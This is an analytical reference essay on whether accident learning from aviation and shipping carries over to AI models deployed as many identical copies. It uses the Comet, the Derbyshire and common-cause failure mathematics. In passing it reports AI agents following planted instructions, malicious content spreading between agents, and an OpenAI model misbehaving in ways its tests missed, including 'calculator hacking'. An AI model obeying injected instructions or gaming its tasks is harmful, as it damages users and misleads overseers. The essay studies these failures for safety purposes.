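# Learning from accidents when identical AI deployments can fail together

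## How aviation and shipping learned from single losses, and how AI copies differ

Accident learning means investigating a failure, finding its cause, and correcting every other machine of the same kind. Aviation and shipping have relied on it for generations. Engineers sometimes call it fly-fix-fly, because a fleet flies, something breaks, and the repaired fleet flies again. A more general name is the accident-learning loop.

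AI complicates this practice because a company can run thousands of copies of one model at the same time, for different customers, and all of them have the same flaws. An input that triggers a flaw may reach many copies on the same day. Developers and customers also change models after release, so a lesson from one version may not fit the next. Some people think identical copies make learning from accidents work better, because one correction can serve them all. Others think simultaneous failure stops the method from working. A third view is that it still works if developers limit how much harm the copies can do before anyone has studied the first failures. Knowing how the loop worked for aircraft and ships helps in judging between these views. It was slower and more error-prone there than the short description suggests.

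### The loop and its results

The loop begins when operators put many units of one design into service, where they meet conditions that the designers did not fully foresee. Sooner or later one unit fails. Investigators recover what evidence they can and work out a cause. The manufacturer designs a correction, and regulators or owners make sure that every craft of the type gets it, including those that have never had trouble. Higgins, who studies air safety at the University of North Dakota, gives an example in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. Early pilots sometimes forgot to lower the landing gear and crashed on landing. After enough of these accidents, the industry installed systems that warn the pilot when the gear is still up. Higgins considers the crashes a heavy loss to suffer for a lesson.

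The long-run results are clearest for airlines. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra divided deaths by passenger boardings to calculate a passenger's chance of dying on a given flight, as MIT News described in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | Passenger boardings worldwide per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
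| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

A passenger in the last period was about 39 times safer than one in the first. The study measures this improvement more than it explains it, but Barnett suggests a combination of causes, including collision-avoidance equipment, better training and the work of regulators and accident investigators. According to Higgins, airlines, unions and government bodies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997, and analysts now search data from ordinary flights and anonymous staff reports for hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. Learning from accidents therefore explains only part of the improvement in the table, probably a smaller part in the later rows.

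Shipping losses have fallen too, though less smoothly. Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026) counts 127 total losses of vessels over 100 gross tonnage in 2016 and 43 in 2025, though the 2025 figure may rise as late cases come in. Losses averaged 111 a year from 2016 to 2020 and 70 a year from 2021 to 2025, but they rose from 56 in 2023 to 79 in 2024. Only a rough comparison is available over a longer period. Allianz Commercial's *Shipping losses hit all-time low despite increasing risks for the whole sector* (2024) put losses thirty years earlier at around 200 large vessels a year. That release used an older count, which had 26 losses for 2023 instead of the revised 56, so the two series are not directly comparable. Neither series adjusts for the number of ships at sea.

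### The Comet: a wrong correction and a second crash

In May 1952, the de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on a scheduled service. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand an unusually large difference in pressure between inside and outside. On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up while climbing out of Rome and fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people on board.

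The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes what followed. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet passenger services and set up a committee to decide what needed changing. Most of the wreckage was still on the seabed, so the committee worked from a list of possible causes: vibration of the control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, fire, a burst cabin, and metal fatigue, which is cracking under repeated loads. It thought fire was the most likely. Engineers then modified the aircraft to cover, as the head of the Air Registration Board put it, "every possibility that imagination has suggested", but the only measures against fatigue concerned the wing.

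De Havilland had a reason to trust the cabin. In 1953 a test section had withstood some 18,000 applications of pressure, against a planned life of about 10,000 flights. The test ended when the skin cracked from fatigue at the corner of a window. The crack showed where the danger lay, but nobody took it as a warning because the section had lasted so far beyond the planned life.

Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. Its height and the time since it had left Rome were about the same as in the first accident. This aircraft had received the modifications, and its cabin had passed a pressure test on 15 February, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYY, Thursday 8 April 1954*. BOAC stopped flying Comets the same day, and the minister withdrew the type's certificate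 of airworthiness within the week.

Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, reasoned that the failed modifications had ruled out many of the other explanations, and that two such similar accidents probably had one cause. They put the whole cabin of a third Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin that bursts in a tank tears without exploding, and investigators can find where the tear began. G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, its cabin split from the corner of a window.

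Meanwhile the navy had been searching the seabed with underwater television, and by the end of August it had raised about 70 percent of the Elba aircraft by weight. The investigators then asked for a search further back along the flight path, and an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof. The piece showed fatigue at a bolt hole near a window corner, and the court concluded that the break had probably started there. Strain gauges on G-ALYU indicated stresses above 40,000 pounds per square inch at such corners, far higher than the designers had suspected.

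Before the fatigue test, engineers had twice loaded de Havilland's own test section to double its working pressure. This permanently stretched the metal at the window corners by an amount too small to see, which lowered the stress there whenever ordinary pressure was applied afterwards. The court thought this at least partly explained why the section had lasted so long. In *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, goes further and calls the reuse of the section the significant misstep. British rules from 1956 required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests.

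The finding was strong but not conclusive. W. Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, accepted that the cabin had burst but doubted that fatigue was the reason. If 3,000 flights was a fair average life, he thought it improbable that two cabins would both have failed after roughly 1,000. The laboratory replied that cabins built to the same drawings vary widely. The Naples aircraft lay too deep for much of it to be raised, so the cause of its loss is still inferred from its similarity to the Elba case.

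Applying the lesson was also expensive. In February 1955 the government told Parliament that the Comet I could not return to airline use without extensive and costly modifications (Hansard, 1955). Commercial Comet flights resumed four years after the grounding, with a new version, the Comet 4.

### The *Derbyshire*: an explanation that changed twice

The four-year-old bulk carrier *Derbyshire* sank in a typhoon off Japan on the night of 9–10 September 1980, killing all 44 people on board. According to *The Derbyshire Re-opened Formal Investigation*, the British government at first resisted holding a formal inquiry because there was no material evidence.

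Evidence came from the *Derbyshire*'s sister ships, which were built to the same design. In 1986 the crew of one of them, *Kowloon Bridge*, reported a growing crack in the deck near the point labelled frame 65 on the plans, just forward of the rear superstructure. The ship then ran aground off Ireland and broke up. *History: Lessons from MV Derbyshire*, by the Royal Institution of Naval Architects (RINA), reports that Peter Ridyard, a marine surveyor whose son had died on the *Derbyshire*, established that all five sisters had cracks near that frame. This looked like a shared flaw that appeared at different times in different ships, and it led the families and their supporters to theorize that the *Derbyshire* had cracked across at frame 65 and broken in two.

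The government now agreed to an inquiry, which was held without the wreck and was inconclusive. Underwater surveys followed in 1996 and 1997. In 1998 assessors reported that the crew had failed to secure a hatch lid on the foredeck, a finding that outraged the relatives, as Marine Link reported in *Derbyshire Ruling* (2000). Two years later a reopened investigation under Mr Justice Colman rejected that finding. According to the government summary in Hansard's *MV Derbyshire*, his report cleared the officers and crew. It criticised the construction at frame 65 but found that this had not contributed to the loss. The weakness was in the hatch covers towards the front of the ship. They met the minimum strength set by a 1966 international convention, but that minimum was too low for a ship of that size.

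The crack in the sister ship was a real defect, but it did not cause the loss. Still, without it there might have been no inquiry. Investigators cannot know which units are "of the same kind" until they know the cause. If frame 65 had been to blame, only a handful of sister ships would have needed correcting. Colman's finding applied to any bulk carrier that relied on the 1966 minimum, and TradeWinds reported that he wanted stronger covers on all new bulk carriers and on 476 existing ones.

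The correction took further years to reach those ships. Colman made 24 recommendations to several bodies, including the ship-classification society Lloyd's Register (Hansard, 2000). In March 2002, more than 21 years after the sinking, a minister said his department was still preparing its response to each recommendation (Hansard, 2002).

### Five conditions for the loop

Both cases produced a useful lesson despite serious mistakes. Five conditions seem to have made that possible. The list is this reference's own analysis; neither inquiry set it out.

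1. The loss is bounded. Each disaster killed people on one craft and left the manufacturers, the investigators and the rest of the fleet able to act. A bounded loss also gives the loop room for error. The wrong correction of early 1954 cost one more aircraft and 21 more lives, which was terrible, and then the work could start again.

2. Failures are staggered. The Elba aircraft failed after 1,290 pressurised flights, the Naples aircraft after 900 and the one in the tank after 3,060. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report explains why such a spread is normal: sheets of metal differ slightly in thickness, rivets and bolts create their own points of stress, and among highly stressed structures built to identical drawings the strongest may last at least nine times as long as the weakest. Aircraft also enter service on different dates and build up flights at different rates. The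 weakest unit therefore fails first and gives warning to the owners of the others.

3. Evidence survives. When the Comets went back into service the investigators had little of the Elba wreck to examine, and the committee had guessed wrong. The *Derbyshire* inquiries changed their answer as more came to light from a wreck on the ocean floor.

4. The design stays fixed long enough for someone to study it. G-ALYU could stand in for the lost aircraft because it was the same in every respect that mattered. De Havilland's test section was no longer the same, after its overloading, and it gave a false answer that took two crashes to expose.

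5. The correction reaches every unit. Withdrawing one certificate grounded every British Comet. Ships are harder, with many owners and an international convention to amend. Airlines also differ in how far they have benefited: in MIT News' account, the group of countries with the weakest safety records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in 2018–2022 as the strongest group, and Barnett remarks that they might in theory catch up faster by applying lessons learned elsewhere.

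The conditions are matters of degree, and one can make up for another for a while. The Comet investigators had poor evidence in the first months, but they could still learn from the accidents because the losses were bounded and came one at a time. If the whole fleet had reached the end of its fatigue life in the same week, having such poor evidence would have been far more harmful.

### What an AI copy is

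An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets them through training, in which a program repeatedly gives the model examples, compares its output with the desired output, and slightly adjusts the weights. The model's abilities and faults both depend on the weights. Because the weights are data, anyone who has them can duplicate them exactly. Here, a "copy" means one of several running instances of a model that share the same weights.

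Two copies can still give different answers to the same question. A language model produces text one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one, often by a weighted random draw called sampling. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of answering some question dangerously, most copies that receive the question will answer it safely, even though they all have the flaw. An operator can reduce the randomness by having the software always pick the most probable piece, which makes copies in the same situation behave much more alike.

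The other source of variation is context, which is everything a copy receives while it is running: instructions from the company using it, the conversation so far, any documents, and results from tools such as a search engine. A bank and a games studio may run the same weights and see very different behaviour, and a fault that appears only with long legal documents may never occur at the studio. A deployment is the model together with its instructions, tools, data and users.

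Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike sampling or context. It is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, and it produces a derived model that is similar to its parent but not a copy. The derived model may keep a flaw of its parent, lose it, or have it in a form that the original correction no longer fixes. De Havilland's overloaded test section is a fair physical comparison, because the overloading changed how that one cabin would fail but left no sign that an inspector could see.

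### Why identity is only part of the difference

Accident learning worked for aircraft even though aircraft of one type are nearly identical, so the fact that AI copies are identical does not by itself explain why it may fail for AI. Every Comet I had highly stressed window corners, and every one in service was heading toward the same failure. Manufacturers build aircraft of one type as near-copies because they could not certify or maintain them otherwise. Modern airliners share software as well as drawings, which is why Airbus could address its 2025 A320 correction to a whole family of aircraft. The last step of the loop is worth taking because aircraft share flaws. If each aircraft had only its own defects, investigators would have learned nothing about the other Comets from the tank test on G-ALYU.

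AI copies lack the physical variation that spread out the Comet failures. Their weights are identical, with no equivalent of a thin sheet or badly placed rivet in one copy, and ordinary use does not wear them out. Differences in sampling and context can still make one copy fail while another keeps working, but how much this spreads failures out depends on the fault and on the inputs the copies receive. A fault triggered by a rare combination of documents and instructions may appear in one deployment at a time, much as fatigue did in the Comets. If a particular sentence triggers the fault in any copy, failures may appear wherever copies read that sentence.

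Engineers call the second pattern common-mode failure, in which several units fail in the same way from one shared cause. It has long troubled designers who fit backups. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that engineers often multiply the failure probabilities of a part and its backup, which is valid only if the two fail independently. In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines within minutes. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it trained pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft dropped out of the cloud.

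Of Downer's examples, the first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, most resembles an AI failure. Its guidance computer produced a number too large for the system to handle and shut down, passing control to a backup. The identical backup reached the same result and shut down a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up 39 seconds into its flight. The same conditions triggered the flaw in both computers together, whereas the flaw shared by the Comets was triggered in each plane separately, depending on how many flights it had made.

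## How shared flaws and shared triggers change warning, damage and evidence

Two Comets with the same flaw broke up three months apart, while the two Ariane computers failed within milliseconds. Reliability engineers separate the root cause of such failures, which is the thing to correct, from the coupling factor, which is whatever makes several units vulnerable to it. Rausand and Lundteigen make this distinction in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, where their examples of coupling factors include the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. Copies of an AI model always share their weights, and often their instructions, tools and data sources too.

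Copies with a shared flaw can fail in three ways. Each copy may encounter a separate trigger at a different time. One trigger, such as a faulty update to a tool they all use, may reach all of them at once. Or one copy may fail and pass the failure to others through messages, files or tools. A small mathematical model of each follows. The models use round numbers for illustration and do not estimate the risk of any real system.

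### Each copy meets its own trigger

Suppose a company runs N copies, and each has a probability r of failing on a given day, independently of the others. The fleet averages N × r failures a day, so the first comes after about 1/(N × r) days. If the company needs T days to find and correct the fault, and keeps every copy running meanwhile, about N × r × T more copies fail before the repair. In the table, r is 1 in 10,000 and T is two days.

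| Copies | Average wait for the first failure | Further failures before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 days | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | 2 days | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 minutes | 200 |

With 1,000 copies, the company has about an 80% chance of finishing the repair before another failure. With a million, investigators get their first case almost at once, but 200 more failures occur while they work on it. To keep the expected number of further failures among a million copies to 0.2, the company would have to finish the repair in about three minutes.

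Both fleets average 10,000 copy-days of use before the first failure, but the large one gets there sooner, which leaves less time to react. Whether that matters depends on how harmful each error is. A company can apologise for 200 wrong answers about opening hours, but 200 wrong drug doses would be a disaster.

The model also assumes that someone notices the first failure immediately. If failures leave no visible sign, the two days begin only when someone notices one, and every failure up to then adds to the damage.

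### One trigger reaches every copy

The same failure rate for each copy could instead come from one kind of event, an input that arrives about once in 10,000 days and makes every copy fail. An engineer watching a single copy could not distinguish this from the previous case, because that copy still has one chance in 10,000 of failing on any day. Across a million copies, separate triggers cause about 100 failures a day, while the shared trigger causes none for 27 years, on average, and then a million at once, with no earlier case to learn from.

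Many triggers will affect only some of the copies that encounter them. The binomial failure rate model, which Rausand and Lundteigen trace to Vesely in 1977, allows for this. Shocks arrive at random, and each unit has the same probability of failing at each shock, independently of the others. In their example, three identical units face a shock about once in 11 years, and each unit then has a one in five chance of failing. Each unit also fails from causes unrelated to shocks, two and a half times as often as it fails from shocks. Even so, with a yearly inspection, shocks account for about 94 percent of the probability that all three are unavailable when needed. Records of single failures would therefore be a poor guide to the causes of joint failures.

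With AI, many copies can fail even when p is well below 1. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested agents, which are AI models that act through tools, in environments with and without various hazards. Agents followed planted instructions in 11.1 percent of the runs that contained them. At that rate, if a million copies of one model read the same planted instruction, about 111,000 would follow it. The rate is an average over 16 models, so any particular model could be much better or worse.

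A shared trigger can reach different copies at different times. Copies might read a misleading web page over several weeks, as their users need it. If they read the page at an even rate over 20 days and the repair takes two days, about a tenth of the failures happen before the repair, but if they all read it within an hour, all of the failures do. The company has useful warning only when the trigger takes longer to reach all the copies than the repair takes to finish.

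### Failure spreads from copy to copy

When failure spreads, later copies fail because an earlier one did. Suppose each failing copy passes the fault to R others, on average, before someone isolates it. If R is 2, one failure leads to two more, then four, then eight, and the total exceeds a million at the nineteenth step. If R is one half, the failure dies out after affecting two copies on average, including the original. At first, the spread depends on whether R is above or below 1, and hardly at all on the size of the fleet.

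Engineers call this a cascading failure and usually distinguish it from common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen quote a 1980 definition of common-cause failure by Smith and Watson that excludes any failure resulting from another. The distinction is useful because cutting the links between copies can stop a cascade before anyone understands the original fault, but does nothing against a trigger that reaches every copy from outside.

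*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments on groups of cooperating agents. In one, researchers put faults into the messages between agents over 29,000 executions, and 21 percent of the resulting failures gave no immediate signal. Groups with a flat layout still completed 53 percent of their tasks because the evidence could travel by another path, while groups arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3 percent. In another experiment, malicious content in shared files reached 60 to 80 percent of agents over up to eight handoffs. Silent failures are especially dangerous in such groups because a copy that nobody isolates has more time to pass the fault on.

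Adding units can make a system less safe. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Having four engines makes a complete loss of power very unlikely, but any of the four could explode. An aircraft with four engines would be lost on about 4 percent of flights, compared with about 2.8 percent for one with two engines. Boeing has used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines. Adding copies to a fleet of communicating AIs carries a similar risk, because a spreading failure can start in any copy.

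### Why copies fail at a rate

These models give each copy a probability of failing because sampling and context can lead identical copies to different results. An overall failure rate can be misleading, as an experiment with repeated inputs shows. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) had three AI models each read official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. On the seven chemicals with more than one statement, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs and Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70.

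Qwen failed every run on three of the chemicals and no run on the other four, so its overall failure rate of 43 percent (30 failures) was not its chance of error on each run. Gemini's seven failures all came from one chemical, which it read correctly on its two or three remaining runs. The researchers had set both models to the least random form of sampling.

The copies in a Qwen fleet would therefore all fail if they all received the same one of those three pages, and all succeed if they received one of the others. In a Gemini fleet, about seven in ten copies would fail on its one difficult page. If each copy received a different page, failures in both fleets would appear scattered. The experiment is too small to establish how common each pattern is, but it shows that the same average failure rate can correspond to very different risks.

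Accident rates can depend heavily on the setting. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* reports collateral damage in 1.5 percent of runs when the surroundings had no added hazards and in 20.0 percent when they had several at once. A company's good accident record might therefore reflect only an easier setting.

### What shared causes do to backups

An operator might use a second copy to take over when the first fails. Whether this helps depends on how often both fail together. The usual way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides each unit's failures into independent and shared ones, and β is the shared fraction. It assumes that a shared cause disables every unit in the group.

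If each copy fails with probability q when needed, the probability that two fail together is

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If q is 0.001 and β is 0.1, the shared part is 0.0001 and the independent part is less than one millionth. The two copies therefore fail together about 1 time in 10,000, whereas multiplying their failure probabilities as if they were independent would give 1 in 1,000,000. Using three copies, or even a hundred, barely lowers the chance that they all fail together, because the shared part stays at 1 in 10,000.

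Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 that gives β values from 0.5 to 10 percent for industrial safety equipment, depending on the type of part and the precautions taken. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites older data between 7 and 40 percent. It also repeats a calculation for a system that needs two of its three units to work. To keep the system's failure probability below 1 in 1,000, each unit would realistically need a failure probability below 0.005, whereas 0.018 would be enough if failures were independent. These values come from hardware and are not a reliable guide to β for AI copies, because AI copies have more in common than two pumps do.

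β may also change as a system improves. Littlewood points out that engineers might make individual units more reliable without removing many of the shared causes. Suppose that, in the example, they eliminate nine tenths of the independent failures but none of the shared ones. Each copy now fails with probability 0.00019, about five times less often than before. The two copies still fail together about 1 time in 10,000, so β has risen from 10 to 53 percent. If a company learned mainly from its frequent, isolated failures, its accident record could look much better while the risk of a joint failure stayed the same.

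Littlewood notes that methods that improve units generally may also find the faults they share. This is a particular hope for AI copies because the flaw behind an isolated failure is present in every copy, so correcting it may also prevent a later mass failure. Littlewood found little hard evidence either way, even for conventional systems.

The beta-factor model also leaves out failures that disable more than one component but not the whole group. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, notes this limitation and uses a more detailed method in its own risk models, which records what share of failure events disabled exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. An AI developer could keep a similar tally by recording how many copies each incident affected. The NRC also adjusts the estimated probability that components fail together when it traces one component's failure to a deficiency that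 could have affected its backups.

### Why separately written programs also fail together

Using different programs does not make their failures independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this is true even when separate teams write the programs to the same specification without talking to each other.

Their argument begins with all the programs that programmers might write for a task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it. An easy input has a θ near zero, and a hard one has a higher value. Now pick two programs at random. On a particular input, both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² across the inputs that the system receives, which equals

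(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second measures how much inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even though they were developed separately. If one program has failed, the input was probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

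Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Under one condition each coin has a 0.4 chance of tails, and under the other 0.6. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would come up tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.26 because the same condition applies to both coins.

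The gap can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In another example, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. No program fails on about 99 percent of inputs, and on the hardest inputs a tenth of them fail. A majority vote among five programs then fails about 100 times less often than a single program, but if failures were independent, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Eckhardt and Lee chose these figures themselves because they had little data. Their model also implies that adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on any input where most programs fail. Later tests found joint failures, first among 27 separately written programs and more recently among 67 language models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026).

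Littlewood describes a similar model by Hughes that fits AI copies more closely because it concerns identical components in varying environments. Littlewood's example is an emergency cooling system with two pumps of the same type, either of which is enough on its own. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, every environment disables either both pumps or neither, so the second pump adds no protection. For AI copies, θ(x) becomes the probability that a copy fails in situation x. Qwen's results on the chemicals match the worst case. Random sampling can move a system away from that extreme, but failures remain linked as long as some situations are harder than others.

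The argument also applies when one copy checks another's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adapts Eckhardt and Lee's formula to software that AI models both write and test. The probability that an error gets through is the writer's error rate times the checker's miss rate, plus a term for their tendency to have trouble with the same tasks. Suppose the writer makes errors on a tenth of tasks, and the checker would miss an error on a tenth of tasks. An undetected error then remains on 1 percent of tasks if the two kinds of failure are unrelated, and on 10 percent if they occur on the same tasks. Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis that AI systems fail together across building, defending and testing, because nobody has yet measured this directly across all three.

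Deliberate variety can reduce joint failures. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods and found that such programs are less likely to fail together. Littlewood adds that they could in theory fail together even less often than if their failures were independent, provided each method is strong where the other is weak. AI copies with the same weights can get variety only from their instructions, tools and other context.

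### How much a million runs can teach

When runs tend to succeed or fail together, counting them exaggerates the evidence. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the standard correction to work on surveys by Kish in 1965. If n runs share a condition and c is the correlation between their results, they carry as much information about the failure rate as

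n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent runs. This is the effective sample size. With c at 0, every run counts in full. With c at 1, they all give the same result and are worth one run between them. Even a small correlation has a large effect when n is large: a million runs with c at 0.01 are worth about 100 independent ones. Ten million would also be worth about 100, because the effective number can never exceed 1/c.

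Random sampling does not remove this correlation. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven AI models to judge the same answers ten times each, with random sampling on. In the main part of the test, the ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Varying the conditions adds much more evidence than repeating them. If the million runs cover 10,000 unrelated situations, with 100 runs in each and the same correlation of 0.01 within a situation, they provide as much evidence as about 500,000 independent runs. Safety tests often have less variety than their size suggests, because testers write many prompts from a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that, with 25 prompts per template family and a correlation of 0.1, a test provides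 as much evidence as one with about 29 percent as many independent prompts.

The correction can change a conclusion. The chemical experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 usable runs but only nine chemicals, so they put its effective sample size between 9 and 267. When they counted each chemical once, they could no longer tell whether a majority vote among the three models was more or less reliable than the best model alone.

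The formula is an approximation, and c depends on the kind of failure being counted. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example where about 1,000 rows of data held as much information as 217 independent rows for a question about typical values, and as much as 621 for a question about high values. A correlation measured on common mistakes may therefore be wrong for rare and dangerous ones.

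Effective sample size measures how much evidence the failures provide, not how much damage they do. If a million copies fail on the same input, a million users may suffer, but investigators have seen how the model behaves in only one situation. Similarly, a million successful runs under familiar conditions may reveal little about a trigger that none of the copies has encountered.

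## The view that identical copies make accident learning work better

Some people see shared weights as an advantage. If a company finds a flaw in one copy of a model, it knows that every other copy has the same flaw and can correct them all with one new version. The Comet investigators had a harder job, because the cabins varied in strength and each aircraft needed its own repair.

A large fleet also reveals faults sooner. More copies fail before the repair is ready, but for everyday errors the added harm may be small.

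### Rerunning a failure on an exact copy

Engineers investigating an AI accident can come close to repeating it many times, whereas the tank test on the Comet G-ALYU gave a single result and ruined the cabin. Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills has paid a fake invoice. If the operator saved everything in the agent's context, engineers can run the case 1,000 times with the same weights, instructions and documents. Say the agent pays the fake invoice in 30 of those runs. The engineers then delete one sentence from the invoice and run the case another 1,000 times. If the payments stop, that sentence was probably part of the cause. They can test other possible causes the same way, changing one thing at a time, and then try their correction on the original case.

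Engineers can also use repeated runs to judge how far to trust a correction. If a copy fails with probability p in some situation, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, this is about 5 percent. Engineers who see 3,000 successful runs after a correction can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate in that situation is now below 1 in 1,000. Correlation between copies does not weaken this evidence, because the situation is fixed and only the random sampling varies, but the evidence applies only to that situation.

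How accurately engineers can rerun an accident depends on what the log recorded. An agent may have read a web page that has since changed, so the operator needs to save the page's content as well as its address. Computers can also round numbers slightly differently between runs, which sometimes changes the agent's text even at the same settings. Engineers can usually reproduce how often a failure happens more reliably than the exact words.

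OpenAI uses a related method on models it has not yet released. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), the company replays earlier conversations using a new model to estimate how that model will behave after launch. For agents that write software, it simulates the tools so that the agents do not affect live systems. OpenAI reports that the method helped it find, before release, a kind of misbehaviour it calls calculator hacking. OpenAI can use the replay to test whether an old problem has returned, but not to explain why the earlier model failed, because the new model is not an exact copy of it.

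### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment is to release a series of increasingly capable models and use what it learns from each to make the next one safer. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that nobody can predict every problem from theory, so developers must also test systems in the real world. OpenAI now expects artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, to arrive through a continuous series of improvements rather than the sudden leap it once expected. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, the failures of the current one are good preparation for the next, whereas lessons from weaker models might be of little use after a leap.

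The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, doubts that progress will be so smooth. He warns that important changes may occur between one model and the next, so that existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. In that case, a developer that waited for visible harm would respond too late.

OpenAI reports that it learned some things about its models only through use. After two years of giving outside developers access, it wrote in an early post that people often misused the models in different ways from those it had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent example, in which a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions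 before it restored limited access. According to OpenAI, improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use.

That example includes every step of learning from an accident, but the only account of its success comes from OpenAI, which made the model. OpenAI had also restricted access to the model before anything went wrong, so the example is weaker evidence that this kind of learning works for a model already in wide public use.

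### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for learning from experience. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They argue that once a capable model is built, institutions still have to find uses for it and change how they work, which happens slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, people will have time to learn from early failures while relatively few copies are doing dangerous work.

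Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose policies that would keep powerful AI in the hands of a few developers, partly because many applications would then depend on the same model and one vulnerability could affect them all. They therefore support learning from failures but do not regard identical copies as an advantage.

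### Trial and error in early flight

Another argument, drawn from the history of aviation, is that developers cannot work out a complete theory of AI safety in advance and will have to learn by building and using AI. The Wright brothers had no theory good enough to guide them, and they found the published aerodynamic tables so unreliable that they made their own measurements. They could not have solved the problem of control without building and flying an aircraft. Modern airlines also became safe through decades of gradual correction.

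The Wrights were careful about which errors they risked, however. They wanted to avoid the fate of Otto Lilienthal, an earlier glider pilot who had died in a crash. They tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and sometimes flew their gliders from the ground like kites. When they went up themselves, they stayed low over soft sand, and they added an engine only after they had learned to control a glider. As a result, most of their mistakes did little harm. Their example supports trial and error when each trial is that safe, but a trial with a million copies in public use could do much more harm.

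### The Airbus A320 correction

The best precedent for the optimistic view is from 2025, when Airbus removed the same software flaw from thousands of aircraft before anyone died.

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark in smooth air when the A320's nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the official record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of American accident investigations.

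Suspicion fell on one of the elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. According to *Single Event Upset*, by SIDC, a Belgian centre that studies the Sun, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. It ruled out everything except a high-energy particle that had struck the computer and changed a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in its data. Engineers have long known about this hazard, and most aircraft systems can tolerate it, but a recent version of the ELAC software, L104, apparently could not. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* points out that Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight.

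On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, and European and American regulators made this compulsory the same day. Affected aircraft could not carry passengers again until mechanics had made the change. Airbus (2025) said around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and reported on 1 December that fewer than 100 still needed work. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated the labour at three hours per aircraft, or $255.

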